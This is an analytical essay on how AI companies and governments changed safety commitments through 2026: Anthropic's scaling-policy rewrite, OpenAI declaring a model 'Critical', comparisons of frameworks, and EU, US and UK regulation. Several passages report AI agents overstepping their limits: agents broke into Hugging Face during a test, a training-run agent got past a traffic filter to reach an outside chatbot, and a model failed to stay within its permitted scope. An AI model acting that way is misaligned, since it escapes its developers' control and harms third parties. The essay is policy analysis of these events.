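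On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. The following week it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. According to CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures*, it applied these safeguards as a precaution, without having determined that the model needed them. So in about a week Anthropic lowered a standard shortly before having to meet it, but also accepted costly safeguards on inconclusive evidence, as advocates of early principles would hope. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* also accused the company of dropping an early promise about ASL-4 without drawing attention to the change. A later addition to the article said that a marked-up document linked from Anthropic's page did discuss it.

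The rewrite of 24 February 2026, version 3.0, removed the pledge to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- The capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it had supported didn't settle the question.
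- American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so there was little prospect of a law that would bind everyone.
- No company could provide the strictest safeguards alone. RAND had described its highest standard for protecting a model against theft as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's main argument was that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. So although Anthropic had learned from experience that its thresholds were blurry, it dropped the pledge mainly because of a forecast about competitors.

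Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave Anthropic a bad incentive. If crossing a threshold would force the company to accept a very expensive safeguard or a pause, the company had a reason to conclude that its model hadn't crossed that threshold. They report that Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, led the rewrite.

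Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that the industry go further and make such models secure enough that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to steal one. Anthropic also promises to publish safety goals and grade itself on them, and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It keeps its existing safeguards and says it will try to match any competitor that finds better ones at a similar cost.

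One change looks particularly awkward. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of a misaligned model. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be confident about such judgements. Two weeks later it removed the threshold, leaving only a higher one for models that double the pace of AI progress. It also no longer promised to make the affirmative case, although it recommended that the industry make a similar one. In the meantime it had started to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models, so it was still examining the danger.

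### What the critics said

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the rewrite of the policy as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. A commenter on the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic told Business Insider it was responding to more intense competition and a lack of effective regulation.

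Anthropic's pledge always had an exception. The 2023 policy allowed the company to relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, many people still thought the pledge was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

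Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later changed their minds. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause. If the company had kept the pledge and relied on the exception, it would have had to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They preferred that Anthropic openly admit it wouldn't keep the pledge. But they expect the change to make a dangerous release more likely, because breaking a public pledge would have caused an outcry, and publishing a report that admits to an unacceptable risk probably won't. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the additional reports.

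This history partly supports both sides. The early principle led Anthropic to build software that screens questions and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to have one. Those who favour waiting were right that nobody in 2023 could define precisely what counted as a dangerous capability. They also expected early commitments to be hard to change, but Anthropic revised this one eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. That made it too easy to change for a promise meant to hold even when it became difficult to keep.

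### The threshold that OpenAI crossed

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The policy sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, the highest being "Critical". For cyberattacks, "Critical" roughly means that a model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The 2025 version called for halting development of any such model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards.

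Reuters reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and that it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities.

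This is the best example so far of a threshold working as its supporters intended. OpenAI defined the danger long before it had a product that might qualify, then applied the label to its flagship shortly before launch, despite strong commercial reasons not to. It also told the public, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) had found no commitment in the framework to alert anyone when a model became Critical.

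The label didn't stop the release. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk, though a committee of the board can overrule it. Nobody outside the company could have forced OpenAI to wait.

The threshold also didn't cover what happened in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, with no malicious customer involved. This was seven weeks before the company declared any model Critical. Because the threshold was based on what a model could do for an attacker, it gave little protection against a less capable model that attacked somebody unprompted.

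A voluntary principle seems much more likely to survive if a company can follow it without falling behind its rivals. OpenAI kept its commitment, but it could meet its threshold by limiting who used certain features and still sell the model. Anthropic withdrew a pledge that might have required it to stop while its rivals continued. The different outcomes therefore don't show that OpenAI is more principled.

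### Twelve companies' frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, compared 12 companies' frameworks against established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria, such as whether the company states the most risk it will accept. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, for the version of its policy that preceded the rewrite. OpenAI scored 33 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

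The scoring standard is deliberately high, so the low scores are less alarming than they look. A more useful comparison is with the 54 per cent a company would score by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. The gap between the median score and this combined best practice is largest for governance, at 20 per cent against 75. Companies could borrow much of this from banking or nuclear power, for instance by appointing an executive responsible for risk, a measure on which eight of the 12 scored zero. On estimating and setting limits for risk, even the combined best practice reaches only 39 per cent, probably because nobody yet knows how to do it well. The science being young therefore explains some of the gaps, but not the one in governance.

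All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. Nine scored zero on looking for kinds of danger nobody has thought of yet, and the other three scored no more than 10 per cent. OpenAI's framework once included a dedicated programme for this, but later versions left it out.

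Stelling and colleagues could follow two companies through a revision, and found that both had weakened some commitments without a clear explanation:

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, outside testing of safeguards | xAI committed to it | No commitment |
| xAI, dangerous use | Will notify law enforcement immediately | May notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, AI that speeds up AI research | For example, twice the pace of 2020–2024 | "Substantially" faster than in the past |
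| Google DeepMind, argument that a model is safe | Will update it after new tests | May update it if necessary |
| Google DeepMind, who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

xAI's history is the most troubling. Its draft framework contained specific limits on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded them. The final framework came out in August without the limits.

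The study has clear weaknesses, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They scored documents, so a company could do well by making impressive promises it then broke, or do badly despite having careful engineers because its policy was short. SaferAI had also helped one of the 12, G42, write its framework, which came third. But the documents now have legal weight. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so changing "will" to "may" could spare it a fine.

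### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The draft sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing whom to hire. It had no provisions for general-purpose models, which have many uses.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 exposed the gap, though member state governments were already working on a provision for general-purpose systems. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the models those systems are built on. France, Germany and Italy opposed these duties that November, preferring that companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct. In December, negotiators agreed on the compromise that became law, which includes extra duties for models above the computing-power threshold.

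The early draft aimed at the wrong thing, or at least missed an important one, as advocates of waiting would predict. The EU avoided being stuck with that draft mainly because it legislates slowly. If the act had passed in 2022, legislators would have had to amend it.

The duties for general-purpose models, which legislators had added last, began to apply in August 2025. The high-risk duties, which had been included from the beginning, were due to follow on 2 August 2026. They depended on detailed technical standards, and the European bodies responsible for those standards were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The National Law Review reported that the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

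An employer that uses AI to sort job applications will therefore not have to comply until more than six years after the first draft. This is a concern for any plan to pass general duties first and fill in the details later, because here the missing details delayed the duties themselves. The duties for general-purpose models were not delayed in this way. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which experts drew up in less than a year, partly from companies' existing frameworks.

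The postponement may have been realistic, since companies would have struggled to comply without standards. It may also have been a response to pressure on the Commission from industry and the American government to go easier on technology firms. Legislators also used experience to tighten the act. From December 2026, the same amendment bans AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or of people without their consent.

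### The American response

The US government reacted to danger several times in 2026 without passing a law. The export-control order against Anthropic in June and the pressure on OpenAI at about the same time lasted only weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Companies that negotiate an end to one restriction also learn little about what will lead to another.

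After the attack on Hugging Face, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers police themselves. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that it was flawed. Ramzanali and Lenhart raise a different objection, that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress under the supervision of a government agency, while AI has no such laws or agency.

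On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, NDTV Profit reported. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the companies committed to policing themselves. In October Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told an audience in Bangkok that the government regulates his children's toys more than the AI he works on, AFP reported.

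The states did more. Illinois will soon require the largest developers to hire independent auditors, and California will designate and oversee organisations that check AI risks. California is probably the best example of a delay that led to a law, since Newsom signed SB 53 a year after his veto. But no disaster had prompted him, and the legislature drew much of its material from the developers' own frameworks.

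Congress had still not passed a law on the most advanced models by early December, about four and a half months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. That isn't long, given that Congress took well over half a year to act on the deaths from Massengill's medicine, which were far worse than anything AI agents had done. A better reason for doubt is that the president's objection has little to do with evidence. In September he told the United Nations that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He argues that the United States has to stay ahead of China, and more incidents wouldn't refute that.

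### Britain's missing bill

In its 2024 manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and didn't say it would wait for evidence. It won the election that July. In September 2025, City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* reported that the government had published neither a bill nor a consultation, although 96 per cent of people in a YouGov poll wanted audits of powerful AI systems. That December, in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour supporter of regulation blamed the delay on "competing priorities". Hansen's left-wing critique, *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, says the promise gave way to a bill to make regulation friendlier to growth.

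Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack. His government's update on AI in September listed no bill on frontier models. Later that month more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, supported a declaration calling for human control of AI and compulsory tests before release. Britain didn't sign it, and testing before release remained voluntary there, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. But officials told developers they expected to see new models in full, and threatened to legislate if companies weren't open enough.

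A cyberattack then disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, and the department announced the disruption on 27 November. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that three days later Burnham told a committee of MPs that attackers had used AI tools and that the world was at a "tipping point". He also relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which thought AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute said it was highly uncertain about the pace, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

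10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 1 December, set out four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the wrong hands. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on these in Manchester in November 2027. The government also announced a cabinet committee on AI and £500 million for testing and defence. It repeated that it would pass a bill on cyber security but didn't mention one on frontier AI.

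An incident did lead to principles within days, but Britain had already published general principles for AI in 2023, and neither set is binding. The cyber security bill would be binding, and would require the operators of essential services, data centres and some IT suppliers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would strengthen potential victims' defences while placing no duties on AI developers, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

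The attack was also an odd reason for a principle about human control. Nobody had publicly identified the attackers or the AI tools involved, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a sharp rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It found that they were faster, more persistent and cheaper, but exploited known weaknesses and gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. That is a good reason to improve defences, but very weak evidence about whether a model might escape its developer. The July attack was much more informative on that question, but it happened to an American company. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the journalist Tom Ough says it took the attack on the department and the institute's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI, which suggests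 that governments respond to the harm nearest to them.

### Rules that came out of experience

Companies turned experience into rules much faster than governments did. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules.

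The new controls soon failed. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet traffic and sent questions to an outside chatbot, Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI then shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests. The same month, it called for developers to make a safety case before continuing frontier training.

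OpenAI's response became more general after each failure. In early July its staff repaired one service. By late September the company was prepared to keep its best models idle until it could justify continuing, which is almost the burden of proof that Wasil and colleagues had proposed in 2024. This supports the idea that people learn good principles from failures. But OpenAI needed repeated failures to get there, and it could withstand them only because the agents had done limited damage.

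Anthropic followed in late November, when Dario Amodei published a second essay on pacing the frontier. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It had also put off the general release of some advanced models until it could better detect misuse. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller experiments would continue and that the delay might last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

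Anthropic's six-week delay came nine months after it dropped its pledge to pause. Six weeks is a real setback when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November. The delay is evidence against the view that the February rewrite had freed the company to race. But Anthropic chose the length and conditions itself, and nobody could have forced it to wait longer.

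Amodei accepts that voluntary promises aren't enough. He wants laws that require companies to assess risks before training or internal use, independent tests, and evaluators inside each company. He also wants regulators to have the power to block a model, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors. Anthropic is voluntarily trying out a 14-day wait, and the difference is a fair measure of how much longer a company thinks it could wait if its competitors had to wait too.

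### Telling learning from erosion

A company that relaxes a safety policy will say it has learned something, and sometimes it has. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies publish a log of every change with the reason for it. They contrast Anthropic, which explained its rewrite at length, with xAI and Google DeepMind, which mostly didn't explain theirs. Explanations help, but a company can explain a bad decision well, so an outsider should also ask whether the reason rests on something discovered after the old version was written. Anthropic's finding that biology tests gave ambiguous results meets this standard. Its fear of losing to less careful rivals doesn't, because Anthropic had already foreseen such competition in 2023 and written an exception for it.

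The timing of policy changes is another clue to whether a company is acting in bad faith. Suppose a company releases a major model every 13 weeks and loosens its policy ten times over several years. If the changes had nothing to do with the releases, one or two of the ten would probably fall in the two weeks before a release, and the chance of six or more would be about 1 in 600. A cluster like that would be suspicious but wouldn't prove bad faith, because people often notice that a requirement is badly written when they first have to apply it, which tends to be just before a release. The direction of the changes would help distinguish the two explanations. Honest corrections should make some requirements stricter, as happened when the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed its air standards. If nearly every change made just before a release makes the release easier, the company is probably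 fitting the policy to the product.

The most direct evidence would come from having independent reviewers with full access apply both the old and new policies to each new model and publish the differences in what they require. If the old policy would have blocked a release that the new one allows, the company would have to show what was wrong with the old requirement or how it had dealt with the danger in another way. Anthropic's outside reviewers could make this comparison, but its current policy requires it to use them only in a few circumstances.

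Governments that put off a decision need a similar record, because otherwise nobody can tell whether they are waiting for evidence or refusing to decide. A minister who says the evidence isn't strong enough yet could publish what evidence would be enough, such as a certain number of confirmed intrusions by AI agents in a year, or a single intrusion that shut down a public service. Neither the British nor the American government had done so by December 2026. Without a published standard, British ministers will be able to interpret the finished investigation of the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions as support for the view they already held.
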